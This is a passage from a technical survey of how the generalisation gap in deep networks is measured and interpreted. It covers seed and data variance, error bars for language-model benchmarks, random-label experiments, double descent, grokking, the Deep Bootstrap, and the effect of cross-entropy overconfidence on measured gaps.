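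Nested cross-validation also works only for certain performance measures. Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, wanted a method for any measure, such as the benefit to patients of following a model's treatment advice. They use the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the observed one with replacement and repeats the whole analysis on each, to estimate how much the result would vary between samples. Running hundreds of splits on each of hundreds of resampled datasets would be very slow, so they reduce the work with a random-effects model, which separates the variation between datasets from the variation between splits of one dataset. Their intervals are for the average performance over training sets, whereas those of Bates and colleagues are for the final model.

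Cai and colleagues also point out that an earlier variance estimator, by Pierre Bayle and colleagues, is valid only if the variation from training is small compared with the variation from testing. Checking this condition for deep networks requires training many of them.

### Retraining the same network

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this variation on five tasks, including image classification on CIFAR-10, two language tasks, and the prediction of which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied each source of randomness 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling both the training and test examples caused the most variance. Changing the initial parameters generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples. Automated searches for good training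 settings, repeated 20 times with different seeds, added about as much variance as changing the initial parameters.

On the three classification tasks, resampling the data caused the most variation. The spread roughly matched the ordinary standard error for one fixed model, so most of it came from the limited size of the test set. The test sets were small and training was fairly stable, so this may not hold elsewhere.

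Averaging several runs helps less than it seems to. Researchers usually tune the settings once and then average k runs with those settings. If the results of any two runs have correlation ρ and variance σ², the variance of the average is

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

which never falls below ρσ², however many runs there are. The shared tuning plays the same role here as the shared training data in cross-validation. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial parameters, even on the most favourable task a large number of runs was worth no more than two runs with independent tuning. Varying everything except the tuning did better at no extra cost, with the equivalent of between two and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. In simulations based on these variances, comparing two methods by a single run each missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements and gave a false positive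 about 10% of the time.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, varied only the seed but tried far more seeds. The CIFAR-10 network had nine layers and took 30 seconds to train. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Picard started from pretrained networks and trained each one further with 50 seeds.

| Network | Seeds | Mean accuracy ± standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
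|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 ± 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |
| CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70 ± 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48 ± 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 50 | 76.83 ± 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

Picard notes that the 1.82-point difference between the best and worst of 10,000 seeds is large enough to be mistaken for a publishable improvement. It is also about what chance would produce, since the extremes of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lie on average about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, which here gives 89.1% and 90.9%. Two seeds typically differ by a few tenths of a point.

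A sweep on one set of test images can't establish Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Suppose two networks have the same population accuracy, and one is right and the other is wrong on 8% of images. On 10,000 test images, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.08/10,000) = 0.28 points. This amounts to 0.2 points for each network, which is nearly the whole spread in the table. To tell a better network from one that happens to suit these images, Picard would have had to test the best seeds on new images.

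Picard says that the CIFAR-10 accuracies are comparable to the state of the art in 2016 and that better training might reduce the spread. The ImageNet spreads are probably too small, because all runs of an architecture started from the same pretrained parameters.

### Error bars for language models

Language models have another source of variation: they usually choose words at random from a predicted distribution, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a benchmark score into prediction noise, from different answers to the same questions, and data noise, from the choice of questions. Prediction noise also includes the effect of the training seed. If researchers retrain a model ten times and test it on the same questions, the spread of the scores leaves out data noise, which the intervals for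 a held-out set measure.

Many published error bars measure variation between runs on the same test problems and leave out the variation from choosing different problems. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores on 30 problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. Three sampling seeds gave standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points, and three independent training runs varied by 0.3 points. Those figures are a fair guide to what another run on the same 30 problems would give. But if the chance of solving a problem were spread evenly between 0 and 1, choosing a different set of 30 problems would move the score with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

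As with image classifiers, pairing two models' results removes much of the data noise, and averaging several answers per question reduces the prediction noise. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Two such models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, but 2 to 4 points are enough if the results are paired and the answers averaged.

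Error bars are wider when test questions come in groups. Miller (2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*) calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. The naive standard error was 0.44 points. Accounting for the correlation between questions on the same passage raised it to 1.34 points, about three times as much.

Retraining a language model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the studies that do it use small models and few seeds. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 20 billion-parameter models, ten with different data orders and ten with different initial parameters. Benchmarks that varied a lot between the last checkpoints of one run (copies of the model saved during training) also varied a lot between initialisations (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86), where R² is the share of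 variance that a straight-line fit explains. One training run can therefore show which benchmarks are noisy. But the noise between checkpoints can still differ in size from the noise between seeds, so checkpoints are only a rough substitute for seeds. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models covered a range of 1.7 points.

Average scores over many tasks vary less between training runs than scores on single benchmarks. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a three-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. A short first phase of training on artificial bracket sequences raised these by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the paired gain varied less than the scores. But on a single grammar benchmark, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Physics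 of Language Models*, a 2025 study with eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly even when the data order was the same, while perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, was relatively stable.

Seeds may matter less for larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The larger models' predictions became more alike again late in training, while the smaller models' never did.

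Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task, can be even less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) compared recipes for training existing models to reason in Greek. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain. The margin of error from the choice of questions was only ±3.4 points.

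The standard deviation of the three scores is σ = 4.4 points. To detect a true difference Δ between two recipes at the 5% level, with a 90% chance of success, takes about

2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ )²

runs of each recipe. That is about 11 runs for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who work for the company that released the models, could afford neither. Three runs also say little about the standard deviation itself. If the scores were normally distributed, a 95% interval for it would run from about 2.3 to 28 points. The scores look more like two ordinary runs and one partial failure, and an average with a standard deviation describes that pattern badly.

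### Predicting the measured gap

Other researchers try to predict the gap from the training data and the network alone, and score their predictions against the measured gap. Noise in the measurement limits how well any predictor can score.

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, used margins to predict the difference between training and test accuracy. The margin of a training example is how far it would have to move before the network changed its answer. They approximated margins at the input and at three hidden layers, rescaled them by the spread of each layer's activations, and summarised each layer with five statistics. They then fitted a linear regression on the logarithms of these 20 numbers. They trained and released 756 networks: 216 plain convolutional networks and 216 residual networks on CIFAR-10,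 and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100. On networks left out of the regression, R² was 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96 for the three groups respectively.

Sampling noise did little to lower these figures. The residual networks on CIFAR-10 had test accuracies of 83% to 93.5%, so on 10,000 test images each measured gap had a standard error of about 0.3 points. The gaps ranged from 6 to 13.5 points, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 if they were spread evenly. A perfect predictor of the true gap would then reach an R² of about 1 − (0.3/2.2)² = 0.98, well above 0.81. (This calculation doesn't use the mean squared errors that Jiang and colleagues print next to their R² values, because they are too large for gaps in such a narrow range.) The ceiling is high because the gaps vary much more than the noise. To get that variation, Jiang and colleagues applied strong regularisation to some networks,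 which reduced the gap by lowering training accuracy. A predictor that works across this range could still fail to rank two good networks whose gaps differ by half a point, because the noise is about as large as that difference.

Jiang and colleagues trained every configuration two or three times, so their 756 networks represent only 288 configurations. If they assigned networks to the ten cross-validation folds at random, many held-out networks would share a configuration with a network in the training folds, and R² would overstate how well the regression predicts the gap for a new configuration.

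Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, studied training procedures rather than single networks. For each combination of settings on the CIFAR datasets, they drew four separate training sets of 4,000 images and trained eight models on each. They measured how much predictions differed between models with the same training set, which they call inconsistency, and how much the average predictions changed from one training set to another, which they call instability. Neither measurement needs labels. The sum of the two rose and fell with the generalisation gap across procedures, and inconsistency alone predicted the gap almost as well, provided that the last steps of training added little randomness. Averaging over 32 models per procedure removes most of the randomness of single runs from the measured gap, but the result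 then describes a procedure and not any one of its networks. It also predicts only whether one procedure's gap should be larger than another's, not how large either gap is.

Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, estimate the size of the gap by following it through training. They compare a network trained on all n examples with one trained without a few of them, and track how much worse the second network does on the missing examples. This difference Δ starts at zero and obeys

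dΔ/dt = −c(t) × Δ + ε(t)

The perturbation ε(t) increases the difference between the two networks because their data differ, and it is proportional to how much the gradients vary between training examples. The contraction c(t) reduces that difference because the networks share nearly all their data. Under assumptions about how losses change with the size of the training set, the average of Δ over training sets approximates the average gap.

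Yang and Chaudhari's estimates came close to the held-out cross-entropy losses for three small network architectures trained on 2,000 examples from two classes of CIFAR-10. The estimates were 0.597, 0.554 and 0.529, and the held-out losses were 0.580, 0.546 and 0.546. The differences between estimate and held-out loss are too small to show which architecture the method suits best. If the loss on single images had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the held-out loss would be 0.01 on 10,000 test images and 0.02 on 2,000, about as large as the differences.

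The method also doesn't remove the need for held-out examples. Computing c(t) from its definition requires Δ, which means retraining the network without some examples and measuring its loss on them. Yang and Chaudhari did this 100 times for each estimate, leaving out 10 of the 2,000 examples each time. Their equation helps explain why the gap stays small during training, but using it to measure the gap is a form of cross-validation and takes far more computation than using a single held-out set.

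## Experiments with networks that fit their training data

Deep networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example, and engineers often train them until they do. The held-out method still works then, but the gap is less useful for explaining why a network makes mistakes, and it can change a great deal as the network grows or training continues. Researchers learned this mostly from experiments in which they changed only the labels, the network size or the training time.

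### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and then on a copy in which each photograph had a fixed random label. Random labels have no connection with the pictures, so nothing a network learns from them can help it classify new pictures. Zhang and colleagues left the architecture, the optimiser and its settings unchanged. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer, although the researchers had expected it to fail or at least slow down a lot.

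The table gives error rates for four networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) or random cropping of the images. Inception and AlexNet, both small versions, are convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detectors across the whole image. Fully connected networks treat every pixel as a separate input.

| Network | Parameters | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
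|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

Every training error is below 1%, while the test errors range from 14% to 90%. Of two Inception networks trained on ImageNet, the one with the lower training error even had the higher test error. It was trained on random labels and got 95.2% of the 1.28 million training images right and 0.11% of the test images. The other, trained on the true labels with the usual regularisation, got 92.2% of the training images right and 77.8% of the test images.

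The measured gap was much larger with random labels than with true ones. For Inception on CIFAR-10, it was 14 points with true labels, with a margin of error of about ±0.7 on 10,000 test images, and 90 points with random labels.

Many theoretical guarantees cannot make this distinction. If a bound on the gap depends only on the architecture, the images and the training method, it has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels the gap really is about 90 points, so the bound has to be at least that large, and it is then no use for a network whose gap is 14. The argument covers VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. It also covers uniform stability, the property behind the theorem by Hardt, Recht and Singer that short training runs have small gaps. (Hardt and Recht are co-authors of the random-label paper too.)

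Regularisation does not explain the difference either. Adding weight decay and random cropping raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 3.3 points. On ImageNet, a network with weight decay and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) still fitted 91% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of random labels from none to all. The networks fitted every version of the training set perfectly, but their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the proportion grew. So a network can memorise wrong labels and still learn something from the correct ones.

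### When the training error is zero

The population loss equals the training loss plus the true gap. For a network with no training errors, that identity becomes

test error = 0 + test error

as Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, point out. The measured gap is still a correct estimate, but it is now the test error under another name, and the decomposition no longer splits the problem into parts.

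The gap can no longer be used to diagnose whether a model needs a larger network or more data. The fully connected network with three hidden layers has a gap of 48 points, which would usually be taken to mean that it needs more data. But Inception had a gap of only 14 points on the same 50,000 images, with slightly fewer parameters, so a different architecture would have helped a great deal without any more data.

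Wrong labels also add to the gap. If a tenth of the labels in both the training and test sets are wrong at random, no classifier can have a test error below 10%. An interpolating network has zero training error, so its gap will be at least 10 points however much data it gets.

Even for a network that fits its training data, the gap arguably measures what the network lost by learning from a finite sample. With unlimited examples it would have nothing to memorise, its training error would equal its population error, and the gap would be zero. Dive into Deep Learning similarly argues that if all the candidate networks reach zero training error, the only way left to improve is to reduce the gap.

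The gap does have a meaning at interpolation, but it overstates the error caused by a finite training sample. The gap compares one network's results on two samples. The error caused by the finite sample is the difference between that network's held-out error rate and that of another network trained on far more data, which would make mistakes too. At interpolation, the gap exceeds this difference by exactly the second network's error rate.

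### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error falls as a model grows and captures more of the real pattern, then rises as the model also starts to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended this curve to larger models and named the resulting shape "double descent". In one experiment, they took 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and computed N random features of each image, which are fixed, randomly chosen functions of its pixels. The model was a weighted sum of these features, fitted by least squares.

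While N is far below 10,000, the model can't fit all the digits. Its training and test errors are close together, and adding features lowers both. As N gets near 10,000, the training error drops towards zero, but the model can only achieve this by putting large weights on features that have little to do with the digits. The test error rises, so the gap widens.

At N = 10,000, the interpolation threshold, there is one feature per example, and in effect only one setting of the weights fits all the examples. The model of this size performed worst of all and could not classify new digits.

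With more than 10,000 features, many settings of the weights fit the digits perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest weights. Adding features gives more settings to choose from, so the smallest weights that fit perfectly get smaller, and the fitted function usually gets smoother. In an illustration with ten data points, the norm of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000 (after scaling for the number of features). The training error stays at zero as features are added, and on MNIST the test error fell below its earlier minimum.

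The least-squares example with 100 training examples, where the error rises sharply as the number of parameters approaches 100, is the left half of this curve. On the right half, the smallest-weight fit with p parameters has an extra error from noise of 100/(p − 101). This falls from about 11 with 110 parameters to 0.11 with 1,000, because the fit spreads the noise over more weights. It spreads the true pattern over more weights too, so adding parameters can also increase the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise attributes double descent mainly to variance, the model's sensitivity to its particular sample, and warns that larger models do not always generalise better.

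The threshold is harder to locate for neural networks. Belkin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits and found the threshold at 40,000 parameters, which is the number of examples times the number of classes. By that rule, a network would need about a billion parameters to reach the threshold on ImageNet. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet has about 24 million, yet it fitted 99.5% of the training images without regularisation.

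In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error of about zero. This number depends on the architecture, the length of training and the labels, and the interpolation threshold is where it equals the number of training examples. They hypothesise that raising the effective model complexity lowers the test error when it is well below or well above the threshold, and may raise the test error near the threshold. They call the hypothesis informal because they have no principled definition of "about zero" (they used 10%) and can't predict how wide the region around the threshold is.

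They reached the threshold by three routes:

- **Model size.** They trained versions of ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes over the training set) after giving 15% of the training images a wrong label. Test error peaked at the widths where the networks could only just fit the data. In a similar experiment with 20% wrong labels, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) put the threshold at width 18, where the standard network has width 64. The peak came slightly before the threshold when the researchers also shifted and flipped the training images at random.
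- **Training time.** Longer training lets a network fit more examples, so a large network can cross the threshold without changing size. Its test error falls, rises and falls again. A medium-sized network that only just reaches the threshold has the textbook curve and does best if training stops early.
- **Sample size.** A larger training set needs a larger network to fit it, which moves the threshold. Some medium-sized translation networks did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000, because the extra data had brought the threshold to them.

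Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained a seven-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels on 30% of the training images. For the first 100 epochs, the network fitted only the correctly labelled images. Between 100 and 7,000 epochs it fitted the wrong labels too, and the test loss rose. The test loss then fell again from about 7,000 epochs until training ended at 100,000. Networks with five and three layers, trained for a million epochs, fitted the right and wrong labels about as well as the seven-layer network, but their test loss never fell a second time.

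#### How often it matters

Double descent occurs in linear models and random forests as well as deep networks, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out. The paper traces it back some three decades before the recent interest.

Double descent is weaker in practice than in these experiments. Most of them use label noise, which makes the peak much larger. Without added noise, ResNets had a plateau instead of a peak on CIFAR-10, but they did have a peak on CIFAR-100. Stopping training at the best moment usually removes the effect, though not on CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, where models typically see most of their text once.

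Whether early stopping helps depends partly on how many labels are wrong. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found that a second descent in test error over training time requires a minimum amount of noise, and that above a higher level of noise early stopping still works well. With 10% of the labels wrong, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found cases where test error was lower at the end of training than at its first minimum. An engineer who sees test error start to rise can't tell from the curve so far whether it will later fall below that minimum.

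#### Why large networks do well

Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent by a preference for small, smooth solutions, which they call a form of Occam's razor. Zhang and colleagues had already fitted MNIST exactly with a smallest-norm model, which had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. The two findings are compatible, because Belkin and colleagues compare norms within one family of features and wavelets change the features. But a small norm is not, in general, a sign of a small gap.

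In a blog post, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019, *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*) fitted a polynomial of degree 1,000 to noisy points from a cubic curve. Gradient descent found a polynomial that had zero training error and stayed close to the true cubic. A reader replied, and they agreed, that this depended on how they had scaled the polynomial terms, which made gradient descent favour low degrees. With another scaling, the training error was still zero but the polynomial fitted the cubic badly between the points.

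Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, turn this into a general criticism. Classical theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a class of models with a small gap. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the single model that training finds, and no theorem connects that with the gap. They think these explanations use the word "simplicity" in place of a theorem. If they are right, nobody can yet infer a small gap from how simple an interpolating network looks, and the gap has to be measured with held-out data.

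### Grokking

An extreme case of a gap that closes late comes from arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables such as division modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about its size or digits. For division, the network trained on a random half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the rest formed the validation set.

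Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy stayed near chance, about 1%, until around 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become almost perfect. For some 99,000 steps, the gap between the two was nearly 100 points. The validation set contained all the unseen equations, so this gap was exact for them. Power and colleagues call the late improvement "grokking".

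The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. For another table, when the training set held 25% to 30% of the entries, removing a further 1% of the table from it raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, the training and held-out accuracy curves stayed closer together. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise as with most other changes to training.

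Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) explain the delay by the size of the weights. Plotted against the norm of the weights, the training loss is shaped like an L and the test loss like a U. A network with large weights can have a low training loss, on the flat part of the L, while its test loss is still high on one side of the U. It generalises only when its weights have shrunk to the norm at the bottom of the U. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. Weight decay is one way to shrink the weights, but it can't be the only cause, since the million-step division run did not use it. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023) also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, and could induce it by adding input dimensions that carried spurious information.

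A wide gap does not always close with more training. On the table x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training entries but did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table in the training set. They might have done so later. After 10,000 steps, a network that would later learn division and one that had only memorised the cubic table would have looked much the same, with perfect training accuracy and poor validation accuracy.

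A gap measured at one point in training therefore shows only how much worse the network, with its parameters at that point, does on new examples than on its training examples. Finding out whether a longer run, a larger network or more data would narrow the gap requires changing that one thing and measuring again. Anyone who then picks the best point on the curve has used the held-out set to make a choice. In one ImageNet run without regularisation, Zhang and colleagues saw test accuracy peak at 63.2% during training and end at 59.8%. They described the difference only as a potential gain from early stopping, since a fair estimate would need another test set.

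### The Deep Bootstrap

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi proposed a decomposition that still says something when the training error is zero. They compare a network f from the "real world", trained in the usual way, with a network from an "ideal world" that never sees the same example twice:

test error of f = test error of the ideal network + (test error of f − test error of the ideal network)

In the main experiment of "The Deep Bootstrap Framework", the real network trains on 50,000 images for 100 epochs. The ideal network has the same architecture and settings and takes the same number of steps, but it makes one pass over 5 million different images. The bootstrap error is the real network's test error minus the ideal network's. It is named after the statistical bootstrap, which reuses a sample in a similar way to the real network. The ideal network's test error and the bootstrap error are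 both computed from test errors, so neither vanishes when the real network fits its training set.

CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so "The Deep Bootstrap Framework" used 6 million synthetic ones, made with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled by a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. Of these, 5 million were for training and the rest for testing. The synthetic images match the real ones only roughly. A network trained on 50,000 of them had an error of 8.8% on the real CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 3.2% for the same architecture trained on the real images. The paper also reports a check with real photographs, in which networks were trained to tell hunting dogs from birds, using 10,000 ImageNet images in the real world and about 155,000 in an approximate ideal world.

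Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi sampled 500 convolutional architectures at random, with between 70,000 and 5.5 million parameters, and found that the test errors in the two worlds were often within 3% of each other. The gap between training and test error could still be large. With purely random labels, for example, the networks in both worlds can only guess on new images, so the bootstrap error is zero while the gap is about 90 percentage points.

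If the bootstrap error is small, the networks that do well on a limited sample are the ones that learn fastest from fresh data. This could explain why the convolutional and fully connected networks in the random-label table both had zero training error but very different test errors. In one comparison, a convolutional network had 6.6 million parameters and a fully connected one had 1.17 billion and could represent every function the smaller network can. Both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It also learned much faster in the ideal world, and each network's test error was nearly the same in both worlds.

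The experiments also show that a larger sample lowers the bootstrap error, but helps mainly by letting the real network improve for longer before it has fitted all its training data and stops. On this account, a network trained on a finite sample does worse mostly because it misses the further progress it would have made on fresh data, and the ordinary gap does not measure that.

#### Soft error

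The 3% figure is for soft error, which is one minus the probability the network assigns to the right answer. It equals the error rate of a network that samples its answers from its predicted probabilities. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi chose it partly because the two worlds were often closer by this measure, and partly for a theoretical reason.

Suppose pictures of a certain kind are labelled "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time. An ideal network learns these probabilities and always answers "cat", so its error rate is 20%. An interpolating network memorises the individual labels and tends to give the two answers in about the same proportions on new pictures of this kind. Its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, and more data won't reduce the 12-point difference. The ideal network's soft error is also 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 32%, so the two networks have the same soft error.

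Soft error is therefore the better measure for studying how networks learn. But someone who uses a classifier usually wants its single best answer, so the 12-point difference matters to them. The two worlds were often reasonably close in ordinary error rate, though less consistently.

#### Where the worlds come apart

The claim holds only until the real network's training error reaches 1%. After that, the real network barely changes, while the ideal one continues to improve.

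The researchers report several failures within that limit. The bootstrap error was larger with small training sets and without data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of training images). It can also be large when test error does not fall steadily, as in double descent over training time. In a linear regression with 1,000 input variables and 20 examples, the ideal world gave far better results. The cross-entropy loss on test images also diverged drastically between the worlds, even where the error rates stayed close.

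The Deep Bootstrap is a way to explain test error, but it can't replace a held-out set. Computing the ideal term takes a hundred times as much data, and anyone who had that data would train on it. The evidence for it is purely experimental, and no theorem establishes when the bootstrap error must be small.

One classifier labelled all the synthetic images. It makes mistakes but always gives the same picture the same label, so the comparison might come out differently with noisy labels. *Generalizing similarity in noisy setups* (2022) repeated the comparison with 10% label noise. Test error rose in both worlds, and more in the real one. The fully connected network diverged from its ideal counterpart after fewer steps than the convolutional one did. A likely reason is that the ideal network trains on each wrong label once, while the real network trains on it in every epoch until it has memorised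 it.

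## How the choice of loss and procedure changes the gap

In the Deep Bootstrap experiments, networks with similar error rates on test images could have very different cross-entropy losses. A network's gap likewise depends on whether it is measured in error rate, squared error or cross-entropy, and the choice can change the conclusion about whether to go on training.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes and is equally confident in all its answers. Early in training, it gives its chosen class a probability of 0.90 and is right on 90% of held-out examples. Its held-out cross-entropy is

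−0.90 × ln 0.90 − 0.10 × ln 0.10 = 0.325

Later it is right on 92% of them, with a confidence of 0.99:

−0.92 × ln 0.99 − 0.08 × ln 0.01 = 0.378

At the late stage the network makes fewer mistakes, but the loss on each one is 4.6 instead of 2.3, so the overall loss is higher. Suppose also that the network is right on 95% of its training examples at the early stage and on all of them at the late stage, with the same confidences. The squared error in the table is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer.

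| Loss | Early: training | Early: held-out | Early: gap | Late: training | Late: held-out | Late: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 0% | 8% | 8 points |
| Squared error | 0.0500 | 0.0900 | 0.0400 | 0.0001 | 0.0785 | 0.0784 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.215 | 0.325 | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.378 | 0.368 |

On new examples, the late network has a lower error rate and squared error but a higher cross-entropy. All three gaps grow, but the cross-entropy gap more than triples while the error-rate gap grows by a factor of 1.6.

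The extra growth comes from confidence. If the confidence is always c, a mistake costs −ln(1 − c) and a right answer costs −ln c. The difference is z = ln(c/(1 − c)), so

cross-entropy gap = gap in error rate × z

Here z is also the difference between the network's two logits, its raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. It is 2.2 at a confidence of 0.90 and 4.6 at 0.99. The formula is only a guide, because real networks are more confident about some examples than others, but it shows that the cross-entropy gap can widen without any change in the number of mistakes.

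### Why confidence keeps growing

Cross-entropy on the training set can keep falling after the network classifies every training example correctly, when the training error rate can no longer improve. If the network's confidence is 0.90, doubling its logits lowers the loss on a correct answer from 0.105 to 0.012 and raises the loss on a wrong answer from 2.3 to 4.4. By then the network gets no training examples wrong, so the increase affects only the held-out loss. The training loss reaches zero only if the logits become infinite, so training can always lower it a little further by making the weights larger.

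In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Its test error and test cross-entropy both fell when they cut the learning rate at epoch 250. The cross-entropy then rose, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was gaining accuracy at the expense of good probabilities.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, looked at which test images caused the rise. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 150 and 250. The average training loss broadly fell throughout, but the average test loss rose markedly after epoch 150. The loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the misclassified ones caused the whole increase. The network had become steadily more confident in its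 wrong answers. (Some of the rise in the average loss of misclassified images may come from the easier ones becoming correct and leaving the group, but this can't explain the rise over the whole test set.)

They also trained networks with focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so confident correct predictions contribute little to the loss. The test loss of these networks stayed low. Their last-layer weights started larger than those of the cross-entropy network and ended smaller, which fits the explanation that growing weights cause the overconfidence.

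Stopping the cross-entropy network early, at the checkpoint with the best calibration on validation data, gave better calibration on the test set but significantly higher test error.

#### Recent evidence

*StutterStigma-TR* (Dölek and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports the same effect in a Turkish language model fine-tuned to sort posts about stuttering into three classes: stigmatising, neutral and supportive. Over five seeds, the validation cross-entropy was lowest at epoch 1.4 on average and had risen by 2.06 by epoch 20. A classifier that gives each class a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10, so by this measure the trained networks ended up worse than guessing. Their best macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that weights the classes equally, was 75.9%. A different regularisation setting reduced the rise in loss to 0.30, but the best macro-F1 was almost the same, at 75.8%. Comparing the two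 settings by late validation loss would therefore greatly overstate the difference in their best classification scores.

Accuracy sometimes falls as validation loss rises. In a CIFAR-10 run in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13, while training loss fell to 0.16. Validation accuracy fell from 74.8% at epoch 6 to 73.6% at epoch 9. Stopping earlier would have been better by both measures, although the deterioration looked much worse in the loss. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found that language models' benchmark scores can improve even while their validation loss rises.

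Overconfidence can make two measures of accuracy move in opposite directions. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open language model Llama-3-8B to answer mathematics problems directly, without written reasoning. On 500 test problems, the chance that a single answer was right rose from 4.4% to 7.4% over four epochs, but the chance that at least one of about 4,000 sampled answers was right fell from 82.5% to 63.0%.

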